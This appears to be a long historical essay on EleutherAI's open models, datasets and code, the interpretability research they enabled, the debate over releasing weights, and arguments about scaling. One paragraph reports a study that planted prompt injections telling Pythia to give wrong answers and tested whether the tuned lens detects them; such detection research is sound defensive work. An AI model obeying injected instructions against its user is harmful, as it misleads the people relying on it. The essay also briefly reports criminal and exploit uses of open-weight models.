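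Leahy's favourite example was research from David Bau's group at Northeastern University and MIT, which worked partly under an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the same sentence through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its value from the first run. If the model then answered "Seattle" again, that activation probably carried the fact.

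They did this for 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last word of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. To check that they had found the right place, they tried to change facts by editing a single layer there:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

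W and Ŵ are that layer's tables of weights before and after the edit, k is the pattern of activations that the subject's name produces, and C summarises the patterns that other text produces. The researchers chose Λ so that the layer would respond to k with the new fact, while C limited changes to its other responses. After one such edit, a model that had described Pierre Curie's work on radiation wrote that he invented the first vaccine, but it did not start describing other physicists as doctors.

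The researchers brought in GPT-J at this stage, testing 2,000 edits on it and 7,500 on GPT-2 XL. They gave each method a score out of 100 for changing the fact, making the change hold in other wordings and leaving similar subjects alone. Their method scored 89.2 on GPT-2 XL and 91.5 on GPT-J. Ordinary retraining on the new fact scored 65.1 on GPT-2 XL but only 25.5 on GPT-J, where it spoiled nearly 90% of the answers about similar subjects. So the method also worked on the larger model, where ordinary retraining did worse, but the discovery came from GPT-2.

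Later work has undercut part of the interpretation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which also used GPT-J, found that the layer where this kind of tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Released weights let other researchers check the claim as well as build on it. GPT-2 has remained useful for this kind of work, and *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing a model's moral judgments, ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and a smaller experiment on Meta's Llama 2.

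### A tool that only worked on GPT-2

A second line of research gives a better reason for not relying on GPT-2 alone. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist decoded activations from the middle of GPT-2 as if they came from the final layer. This method, called the "logit lens", showed a rough guess at the next word turning into the final prediction layer by layer. When nostalgebraist tried it on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, it mostly produced nonsense.

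Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, and on the smallest of Meta's OPT models. Different layers can represent the same information in different ways, so the final layer's decoder misreads the earlier ones. They trained a small translator for each layer to convert its activations into the form the final layer uses. Because the translators learn to match the model's own final prediction, training does little to encourage them to add information that the model lacks. This "tuned lens" gave better predictions across the models they tested, the largest of which was GPT-NeoX-20B.

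They also used the tuned lens to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to make a model disobey its user. On nine tasks, they inserted a command telling Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model to give a wrong answer, and checked whether its layer-by-layer predictions looked abnormal. This detected the injections perfectly or almost perfectly on five tasks. But an existing method that uses only one layer did just as well on those five, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine. The results were promising for an early form of the attack, but they did not give developers a clearly better detector.

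A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 could have mistaken the logit lens for a general way of reading language models. Comparing several model families showed that it was not. GPT-Neo, the first model on which it failed, was not especially large, so in this case having a variety of models mattered more than having large ones.

When Black and colleagues argued for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, they cited the logit lens and the fact-editing work as examples of research that public models had made possible. They were right, but most of that research used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released.

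The same doubt applies to the best-known method researchers tried on Pythia. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what the unit does. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list, in the hope that each entry, or "feature", stands for one idea. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports trying this on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and finding the features easier to interpret than what other methods produced. The paper thanks Biderman and Gao for comments on drafts.

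Those models are smaller than GPT-2 XL, so size was not the reason to use them. Anthropic published its own version of the method the following month, using a tiny model it had trained itself. So the method would probably have appeared in 2023 even without Pythia. But Pythia let people outside the companies reach the result at about the same time and test it.

The leading work then moved to models whose weights outsiders could not access. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes in its references. Researchers have also become more doubtful about the method. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features that look clean can still mix several meanings or duplicate one another.

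### The checkpoints nobody wanted

EleutherAI had expected more interest in how models develop during training. It saved checkpoints throughout GPT-NeoX-20B's training run, which caused those crashes, and promised to share the checkpoints with anyone who asked. Looking back at the end of 2022, it reported that it had received "zero serious requests".

On 16 December 2022, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models designed for this kind of research. Within a week, two papers had cited the models and a dozen people had written to say they were excited about them. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints for each. Every model was trained on the text in the same order, and a tool lets researchers look up exactly what text a model had been trained on up to any point.

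The comparison is an imperfect test of what researchers want, because interest in interpretability was growing in the ten months between the two releases, and researchers had to ask for the GPT-NeoX-20B checkpoints but could download Pythia's. A paper that cites a model in its first week must have been nearly finished before the release, so the two citations are better evidence that some people were waiting for the models than of new research.

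Even so, Pythia was easier to use. Running GPT-NeoX-20B took one professional graphics card or two expensive consumer ones, and fine-tuning it took much more. GPT-NeoX-20B was also a single model, so a researcher could not tell whether a change seen during training also happened at other sizes. With Pythia, a student could work out an experiment on a small model and then repeat it on larger ones.

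Research on Pythia also provided one of the better answers to the people who had told Leahy to use GPT-2. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models answer questions more accurately when the subject appears often in their training text. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a link between frequency and accuracy appeared after about 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through training. In smaller models it was mostly absent. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and one public checkpoint, so someone studying it would probably have missed both the effect and when it appeared. Finding the effect required a model about twice the size of GPT-2, which is still well short of 20 billion parameters.

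### Whether other models would have done

By the end of 2022, researchers could also get large models from Meta and BigScience. Biderman and colleagues compared the main model families. The last column gives the smallest number of checkpoints for any model in each family.

| Family | Released by | Number of models | Parameters | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 4 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 1 |
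| GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 6 | 125 million to 20 billion | 30 |
| OPT | Meta | 9 | 125 million to 175 billion | 2 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 5 | 560 million to 176 billion | 8 |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 16 (8 sizes) | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 |

For research on finished models, OPT and BLOOM were reasonable substitutes for EleutherAI's models, and both scored about as well as Pythia on ordinary tests. Bau's group could not have used OPT or BLOOM in early 2022, but Meta had released models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters in December 2021, and one of those could probably have replaced GPT-J. EleutherAI's large models therefore mostly let this research start earlier, in June 2021, when GPT-J was released, instead of at the end of that year or some time in 2022. The substitutes were not wholly independent of EleutherAI, since Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile and two of EleutherAI's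 members worked on BLOOM.

Substitutes for Pythia are harder to find. OPT and BLOOM had too few checkpoints to follow training closely, and BigScience had not yet made BLOOM's training text public when EleutherAI began Pythia. Belrose and colleagues needed Pythia's checkpoints to show that a model tends to need more layers to answer questions it learns late in training. Pythia also did the least of the releases to widen access to powerful models, because it was smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B and much larger models were already public.

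At about this time, EleutherAI moved from building large models to studying them, explaining that other organisations were now releasing their own. Until then, it had done little alignment research as a group. By its own account, members had mainly discussed the subject on the server while they worked on other things. The early safety benefits of its models therefore depended largely on what other people did with them.

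Private access could have served some of those people. Belrose and colleagues needed non-public text that Meta had held back from OPT's training, and a member of the OPT team helped them train a lens on it. An established group like Bau's could probably have made a similar arrangement with a company. Nostalgebraist, who found that the logit lens failed on GPT-Neo, was a blogger with no institution to vouch for him and would have had a harder time getting access.

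## How released weights, data and code reached other developers

Outside researchers could study EleutherAI's models, but anyone else could download them too, including companies trying to catch up with OpenAI. EleutherAI defended its policy in a blog post in mid-2021, when it had released only the small GPT-Neo models and still planned to give away one like GPT-3. It said it was "quite certain" that such a release would be good for society.

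### The 2021 case for release

EleutherAI argued that some important safety research needs large models, partly because certain abilities appear only at larger sizes. It also thought the first transformative AI might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing models. GPT-3 had been around for a year without causing a catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe to study, and researchers could use them to prepare for dangerous ones.

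This covers only the harm the model itself might do. A harmless model can still help somebody build a dangerous one sooner, and the post hardly discusses that. In their 2022 paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues did concede that releasing it might speed up capabilities research. They judged that the benefits were greater but did not try to estimate the speed-up.

EleutherAI also thought that withholding a copy of GPT-3 would achieve very little, because more than 99% of the damage was "done the moment the paper was published". OpenAI's paper had shown that building such a model was simple in principle and mostly took money. EleutherAI's own experience partly supports this. For GPT-NeoX-20B, it copied the batch size (how much text the model reads between adjustments) from the largest GPT-3 model and estimated the learning rate (how big the adjustments are) from the values OpenAI had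 published for two GPT-3 models.

The post gives no calculation behind the 99%, though, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Leahy's own view that hardly anyone knew how to train large models in 2020. If he was right, OpenAI's paper had left out a good deal, and EleutherAI later published much of it as working code, cleaned data and trained weights.

The post's next claim was that well-funded organisations would get the technology whatever EleutherAI did. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at six months at best, and EleutherAI listed six other projects as evidence that the imitators were coming. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG were older than GPT-3 and no more than a tenth of its size. The first close equivalents, from Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea, came about a year after GPT-3. But EleutherAI was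 right that other organisations would build such models. By early 2022, according to Black and colleagues, nearly a dozen language models had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

EleutherAI then stretched the point, saying that if random volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". The volunteers never built one. They trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 of Nvidia's best chips at the time, and by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token), the run took less than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Most people could not have afforded even that. Free weights make the biggest difference to people without the money to train a model, and an argument about well-funded companies does not cover them. Delaying even those companies by some months matters to anyone who thinks there is little time left to solve alignment.

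The post dismissed restricted access as "security through obscurity", a phrase security engineers use for systems that are safe only while attackers do not know how they work. Security engineers generally prefer to publish a design so that others can find its flaws and the owner can fix them. But nobody can fix a model after releasing its weights, because anyone who has the old file can keep using it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or cut off a customer at any time. Weights are also somewhat like passwords and keys, which security engineers keep secret even when the design is public.

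EleutherAI had a stronger argument about propaganda, the misuse that people worried about most at the time. It pointed out that troll farms were already cheap and that faked photographs had not led to a ban on Photoshop. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile. It gave no evidence for these figures either, and less dangerous actors did use its work. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that helped criminals write fraudulent emails and apparently ran on EleutherAI's GPT-J.

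Black and colleagues also complained of hypocrisy. They wrote that the people who argued against releasing large models did not propose to stop using such models themselves and only wanted to stop others. This criticism is fair of a company selling access to its own model, but it doesn't apply to someone who would have preferred that nobody build larger models at all.

In the same post, EleutherAI also said it would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with one quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might be capable of. A model of that size would be about 5,700 times as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI had no prospect of building anything like it, so the promise did not restrict the group's work, and it did not bind anyone who used the group's code.

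Parameter count has also proved to be a poor warning sign. No open-weight model of 2026 has close to a quadrillion parameters. Yet *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working one-click attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

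### Weights

Small companies built products on EleutherAI's models almost immediately. In EleutherAI's history of 2021 and 2022, the engineer Wes Brown recalls loading GPT-Neo onto a small computer because he wanted an AI storyteller. He then joined Anlatan, whose first product, the story-writing service NovelAI, ran on EleutherAI models. Anlatan and CoreWeave, the cloud company that had supplied the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, also set up GooseAI, which sold access to language models. Its customers could use GPT-NeoX-20B a week before the weights came out.

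EleutherAI's permissive licence mattered because Meta let people use its OPT models only for research. A start-up that wanted to sell a product in mid-2022 could not simply switch to them. Businesses were still using EleutherAI's older weights a year later. In March 2023 the software company Databricks retrained GPT-J on examples of instructions and answers to make Dolly, a rough imitation of ChatGPT. It based the second version, released the following month, on Pythia.

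EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one program that fetches a model every time it starts can account for thousands of them. But the total suggests that the models reached far more people than the few research groups that published papers on them.

None of this was much use to a frontier developer. OpenAI had no reason to want GPT-J, which performed about as well as one of its own smaller models from the year before. Start-ups, hobbyists, academics and some criminals benefited, but the advantage was brief. GPT-NeoX-20B led the publicly available models in February 2022, but by the end of the year EleutherAI ranked it joint sixth. A company that waited ten months could have had a better model, which limits how much time the weights could have saved anyone, unless EleutherAI's example encouraged the later releases. It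 may have helped a little with BLOOM, since two EleutherAI members worked on that model.

CoreWeave may have gained more from GPT-NeoX-20B than any model developer did. It was building a new cluster of chips for the project, and Brown and EleutherAI's volunteers helped get the network between its servers working. By 2025 CoreWeave was renting computing power to Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave would probably have entered that business anyway, since demand for AI chips was growing fast and EleutherAI was a small early customer that did not pay. Still, helping CoreWeave is one of the few ways the project could have directly helped frontier AI development.

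### The Pile

Large companies made more use of the Pile. *The Pile* (2021), the paper describing the dataset, reports that it combines 22 sources, 14 of which were new as datasets for language models. EleutherAI repeated the sources it thought best, so one pass through the collection covers about 1,254 gibibytes of text, although the files hold only 825. (A gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte.) Models the size of GPT-2 did significantly better in many subjects when trained on the Pile than on raw web pages or on CC-100, a filtered collection of web pages.

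Several developers with far more money than EleutherAI took text from it.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | What came from the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | Training text |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 11 of 15 component datasets |
| Research models | Anthropic | December 2021 | Up to 52 billion | Most of the smaller components |
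| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | Up to 175 billion | Several components |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | Up to 65 billion | One of two collections of books |

AI21 Labs privately confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had used the Pile. Its model, Jurassic-1, was slightly larger than GPT-3. The Pile, which volunteers had assembled, also went into Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG. That model was about three times as large as GPT-3 and was then the largest of its type. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) calls the team's work on choosing and cleaning its data "a key ingredient to the success of the model" and reports the best results to date on several language tests.

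The Pile, a free, documented collection, perhaps saved Microsoft and Nvidia weeks or a few months of work by a small team. They could certainly have collected the text themselves, since they processed two large snapshots of the web for the same model, Megatron-Turing NLG, and most of the Pile's sources were already public in some form. The model did not lead for long. In March 2022 DeepMind reported that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and much more training text, beat both Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG. DeepMind had used the Pile only to test Chinchilla.

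Anthropic's use of the Pile could have mattered more in the long run, since Anthropic was a new company with a small staff in 2021 and has the leading public model in December 2026. But the Pile supplied only the smaller parts of Anthropic's training text, and most of the rest came from its own filtered web pages and from books. The Pile's share was smaller still by the time Meta built LLaMA. It supplied only some of LLaMA's books, which together made up 4.5% of the training data. Others came from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books.

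LLaMA's training data included Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors later sued Meta and other companies that had trained on it. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed text.

### Code and tests

EleutherAI also used a lot of the companies' code. It built the GPT-NeoX library, its software for training large models, on Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which split a model too big for one chip across many. EleutherAI split each layer of GPT-NeoX-20B across two chips and divided the layers into four stages, so a full copy of the model occupied the eight chips of one server. Chips in the same server can exchange data much faster than chips in different servers.

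The library made this easier for organisations without their own training software. Stability AI, a London start-up known for image generation, trained language models with a modified copy. Microsoft and Nvidia did not need the library because they had written the parts of it that handled the most demanding tasks.

They did, however, test Megatron-Turing NLG with EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many standard tests on a language model in a consistent way. Before it existed, teams tended to write their own testing code, which made scores hard to compare. The company Hugging Face also used the Harness to run the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking it started in 2023.

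A shared testing method helps people find out what a model can do, which matters for safety, but a public ranking also encourages developers to compete for higher scores. The leaderboard ranked open-weight models, so most of that pressure was on developers behind the frontier. OpenAI and Google could already test their own models, and the Harness mainly made their published results easier for others to check.

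### Design choices

The clearest benefit to a frontier developer came from a small change to the transformer's design. A transformer's layers contain an attention step, in which each word draws on information from other words, and a feed-forward step, which processes each word separately. GPT-3 and most earlier models did these one after the other. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, who built GPT-J, fed the same input to both steps and added the results:

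output = x + Attention(N(x)) + FeedForward(N(x))

Here x is the layer's input and N rescales it to keep the numbers in a manageable range. When a layer is split across several chips, the chips have to stop and combine their partial results after each step. The new design lets them combine results once for both steps. Black and colleagues report that the design made training 15% faster in Wang's software, and that the loss fell about as quickly as before early in training.

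Google adopted the design for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that it announced in April 2022, and credited Wang and Komatsuzaki in its paper. It measured a speed-up of about 15%, which saves roughly eight days on a two-month run. The saving recurs with each later model that uses the design, but not every developer adopted the design. Meta kept the older arrangement for LLaMA.

Rotary position embeddings spread further. Attention does not by itself take account of word order, so a model needs some way to represent where each word stands. GPT-3 learned a separate set of numbers for every position. Jianlin Su and colleagues, working in China, proposed a different method in 2021. In ordinary attention, the model compares the words at positions m and n with the score

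xₘᵀ W_qᵀ W_k xₙ

where xₘ and xₙ are the lists of numbers that represent the two words, and W_q and W_k are tables of learned weights. The rotary version inserts a rotation:

xₘᵀ W_qᵀ R(n−m) W_k xₙ

R(n−m) rotates the i-th pair of numbers by the angle (n−m)θᵢ, where θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d) and d is the length of the list. Some pairs rotate quickly with distance and others slowly, so the model can detect both small and large gaps between words. The rotation depends only on how far apart the words are, so it is the same for a phrase at the start of a document as at the end. EleutherAI found in early trials that rotating only the first quarter of the numbers gave the best balance of performance and speed.

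Su's group had published rotary embeddings openly, and EleutherAI tested the method early, wrote about it in English and used it in GPT-J. Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA both used rotary embeddings, and the LLaMA paper cited GPT-Neo as the inspiration. Google and Meta could have found the method without EleutherAI's help. But EleutherAI had shown that it worked in models with billions of parameters, which probably led both companies to trust it sooner and so advanced the frontier, though by months at most.

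Google could have learned about both changes from a blog post or a few lines of code, without anyone releasing weights. A group that kept its models private but discussed its engineering freely would have passed on the same benefit.

### Image generation and Stability AI

EleutherAI's server also became a centre for making pictures from text. OpenAI had announced an image generator, DALL-E, in January 2021 without releasing it, but did release CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. In July 2021 it also released some diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step. These could draw only the kinds of object in a standard image collection, which, according to EleutherAI, was why OpenAI had considered them safe to release.

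Six days later Katherine Crowson combined the diffusion model with CLIP. At each step of removing noise, her program adjusted the picture slightly to raise CLIP's score for how well it matched the user's caption. This let the diffusion model draw things far outside its original categories. VQGAN-CLIP, an earlier EleutherAI method, had used the same idea with a different image model. By the group's account, that method was already widely used before anyone wrote the paper.

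The pictures were clearly worse than DALL-E's, as EleutherAI admitted, but the method needed no expensive training and ran in a free online notebook. The case also suggests that judging releases one at a time can miss what they make possible together. OpenAI had assessed a model that seemed limited, and an outsider removed the limit in under a week by adding another model that OpenAI had also published.

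OpenAI gained little from Crowson's method. Later in 2021 it compared CLIP guidance with another technique and found that people preferred the other technique's pictures. The people who developed these methods at EleutherAI mattered more than the methods. Most of those with image-generation experience joined Stability AI, which in August 2022 released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator good enough to compete with the closed ones. EleutherAI says its members "seeded or contributed to" the project, but it can claim only part of the credit because researchers in Munich had developed the central technique. Stability also gave EleutherAI the support it needed to recover after most of EleutherAI's leaders had left.

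### CarperAI and Conjecture

CarperAI grew out of the same community in spring 2022. Its founder, Louis Castricato, had noticed that nobody was trying to make an open equivalent of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Within eight months CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. It was a separate organisation, and EleutherAI did not direct its work.

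CarperAI's main product was trlX, a library for reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers had developed the method to make AI systems do what people want. It also makes models much more useful, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

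CarperAI wanted every laboratory, in universities and in industry, to be able to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind already could, so they didn't need trlX. It helped less advanced developers with a step that would otherwise have taken specialist knowledge. Other free tools for the same method existed or soon followed, so CarperAI's contribution was convenience and timing. Even so, EleutherAI's 2021 argument, which justified its releases by the research they would allow, fits trlX less well than GPT-Neo, because CarperAI set out to spread a technique that also made products better.

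Conjecture, Leahy's company, instead kept most of its results private. It had grown to 18 people by the end of 2022 and studied how language models work internally, but it also built software to train and deploy models very quickly. Publishing so little limited any effect this work had on other developers.

### OpenAI's reaction to Stability

Open releases can also speed up a frontier company by worrying its leaders. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced some direct evidence of this in 2026, when it made public an email that Sam Altman had sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman proposed that OpenAI create and release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary people's computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does".

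Altman gave the board two reasons for OpenAI to release a free model. He thought it would discourage others from publishing models of similar power, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

His colleagues disagreed about how far to go. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces 2022 messages in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company was treating open source as a side show and "not going far enough to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, who ran its technology, wanted to get OpenAI's tools to as many developers as possible, partly to keep its lead. But she said that rushing something out within a couple of weeks in response to a rumour about Stability was "not in line at all with my motivations".

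This is good evidence that open releases put pressure on OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they changed what it did. OpenAI never released the model Altman described. Two months after the email, it launched ChatGPT and kept the weights private. It did not release another open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025. Stability's own language models, released in April 2023, were much smaller than GPT-3.

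OpenAI also had stronger reasons to hurry. According to a court filing quoted by Heath, Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure a further $10 billion. Musk's lawyers wrote the filing, so it presents OpenAI's motives as unfavorably as possible, but a condition worth $10 billion would put pressure on any company. OpenAI could give away a model like GPT-3 because it already had a far better one, GPT-4, which it had demonstrated to Bill Gates in August 2022, more than a month before the email.

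In the email, Altman named Stability, whose image team had come largely from EleutherAI's server and which was helping to pay for EleutherAI's revival. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B had been public for eight months, but Altman evidently did not think it had filled the gap. A well-funded company with a popular product worried OpenAI more than a volunteer group's weights did, so EleutherAI may have influenced OpenAI most through the people it trained.

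### Open-weight models in late 2026

When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, the much older GPT-3 was still better at most language tasks. Open-weight models have since come much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

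Using its own index, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. At the rate closed models are improving, a gap of that size means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. The gap is wider in hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

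| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |

The estimates use different tests, so the table does not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The estimates probably also understate the gap. Developers can train their models on questions like those in public tests, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

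Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon closed the gap by training their own models, at a cost no volunteer group could meet. None of them needed GPT-J's weights, so EleutherAI should not get the credit, or the blame, for the change since 2022. The companies did inherit rotary embeddings, public tests and a habit of releasing models that EleutherAI had helped to establish, but nobody can know how much later a company like Moonshot would have caught up without the group.

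The record since then supports EleutherAI's claim that well-funded organisations would copy whatever the leaders built, but not the conclusion that one more release therefore makes no difference. Some of those organisations caught up by using other people's open work. Releases like EleutherAI's therefore helped spread the technology, and that spread cannot simply be used to justify them.

Developers have to judge again for each model whether releasing it is harmless. GPT-NeoX-20B was far behind the frontier, and even frontier models could not do much damage then. A model three months behind today's frontier is much more capable than anything that existed in 2022, as the Firefox attacks show. Developers also share less of what researchers need. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full account of training data that the accepted definition of open-source AI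 requires. Companies can build products on these weights without that account, but researchers need it for the kind of study that Pythia made possible.

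## Did arguing for scale speed up scaling?

Branwen gave other developers no weights, data or code, so if he sped up AI development, he did it by persuading people. Every laboratory has to divide its computers between a few very large models and many smaller experiments, and managers who come to believe that size alone makes models more capable will give the large models a bigger share. The same belief can lead an engineer to learn how to train large models, or an investor to fund a company that trains them.

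An essay can speed up scaling only by persuading readers who do not already agree with it and who can act on it. In 2020 very few people could decide to spend millions of dollars on one language model, so how much Branwen could have changed depends largely on what they already thought.

### The case for scale

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen was more impressed by GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt than by its test scores. Nobody had designed it to do this, and GPT-2 had apparently been too small to do it well. He saw the same pattern in programs that played games, recognised images and controlled robots. Problems that researchers had tried to solve with clever designs tended to go away when they made a simple network much larger and gave it more varied data.

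Addition illustrates Branwen's explanation. Early in training, a network can reduce its errors most easily by memorising common sums. As it trains on more sums, the memorised list has to grow, and eventually a general method of adding predicts the text better and takes up less room. A small network, or one trained on little data, never reaches that point. Branwen thought GPT-3 had learned to learn from examples in the same way, because it had seen too many kinds of task to memorise each one. He offered this as a suggestion and said that researchers still disagreed about why large networks work so well.

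Branwen also thought there was a lot of room left to scale. GPT-3 used a design from 2018 and a text collection that would fit on a laptop. Its training took only about twice as much computing as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He had expected the returns from scaling to shrink by about 100 billion parameters, but at 175 billion they had not. He estimated that a developer could reach trillions of parameters for perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

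In a footnote, he estimated how much computing a model would need to predict text as well as a person does. From patchy evidence he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a human, which put the human loss at 0.86. He then used the loss formula for the GPT-3 family:

2.57 × (3,640 × x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

Here x, the multiple of GPT-3's computing that the model would need, is about 2.2 million. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, one would reach that scale around 2027. At 2020 prices the run would cost on the order of $10 trillion, but falling costs might bring that down to $1 billion by 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the doubling to stop soon. Still, the argument gave readers who accepted it a reason to build bigger models and a rough idea of the price.

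### Who would bet on it

Branwen thought few organisations would act on the idea. He described Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, as too practical and too focused on the short term. DeepMind, also owned by Google, had the money and the people, but he thought it expected to rebuild the brain's abilities one by one, with a new algorithm for each, over another decade or two. He dismissed Facebook and Tesla as uninterested. He was unsure about Chinese companies, which seemed open to the idea but could earn easier money from surveillance and online shopping.

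That left OpenAI, which he compared to a start-up betting on a truth that its rivals rejected. It could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose. The rivals could have copied GPT-3 fairly easily, he wrote, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions". On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he added that nobody had yet passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. (He left out "sparse" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each word.)

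If this diagnosis was right, and laboratories had the computers and the money but lacked conviction, the essay was riskier than it looks, because Branwen was trying to supply that conviction. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb could be built.

However, OpenAI had already given away the equivalent secret by publishing its paper, and Branwen did not expect his essay to have much effect. He wrote that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies, let alone start an arms race. Branwen told Patel that he wrote the essay because he was angry. The paper's chart of GPT-3 learning from examples had convinced him, and then he saw people scoffing on Twitter.

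### Two memories of 2020

Leahy remembers 2020 differently. In 2022, he defended EleutherAI against the charge that it had drawn attention to scaling. He said that everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind knew about scaling and had worked it out very fast, and that only the alignment community had not known.

If Branwen is right that most researchers doubted scale, its advocates could have made a large difference by persuading them. If Leahy is right that the leading laboratories already understood it, the advocates told them nothing new. Each man's account also suits him, since Branwen's makes him one of the few who saw what was coming and Leahy's clears EleutherAI of having alerted anyone.

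They were partly talking about different people. Branwen was describing the whole field as he saw it in papers and on Twitter, and his account of it holds up well. In May 2022, two years after GPT-3, he still called scaling "a minority paradigm" in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and said many researchers were extremely hostile to it.

Nostalgebraist, the blogger behind the logit lens, studied language models closely and also disagreed with Branwen. He predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (2021) that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way GPT-2 was not, and that they would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. He attributed the opposing argument to both Branwen and "bmk", the handle of EleutherAI's Leo Gao, so Branwen was not the only outsider making it.

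Leahy's remark about the alignment community has some support too. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and probably the best-known writer on AI risk, did not expect scaling alone to bring such large advances. Yudkowsky seems to have thought that somebody would first have to discover a revolutionary key to AI. If people like him were the last to know, much of the effect of Branwen's essay was to warn those who wanted to prevent a disaster. That would have been a benefit, although some people with the same worries went on to build large models themselves.

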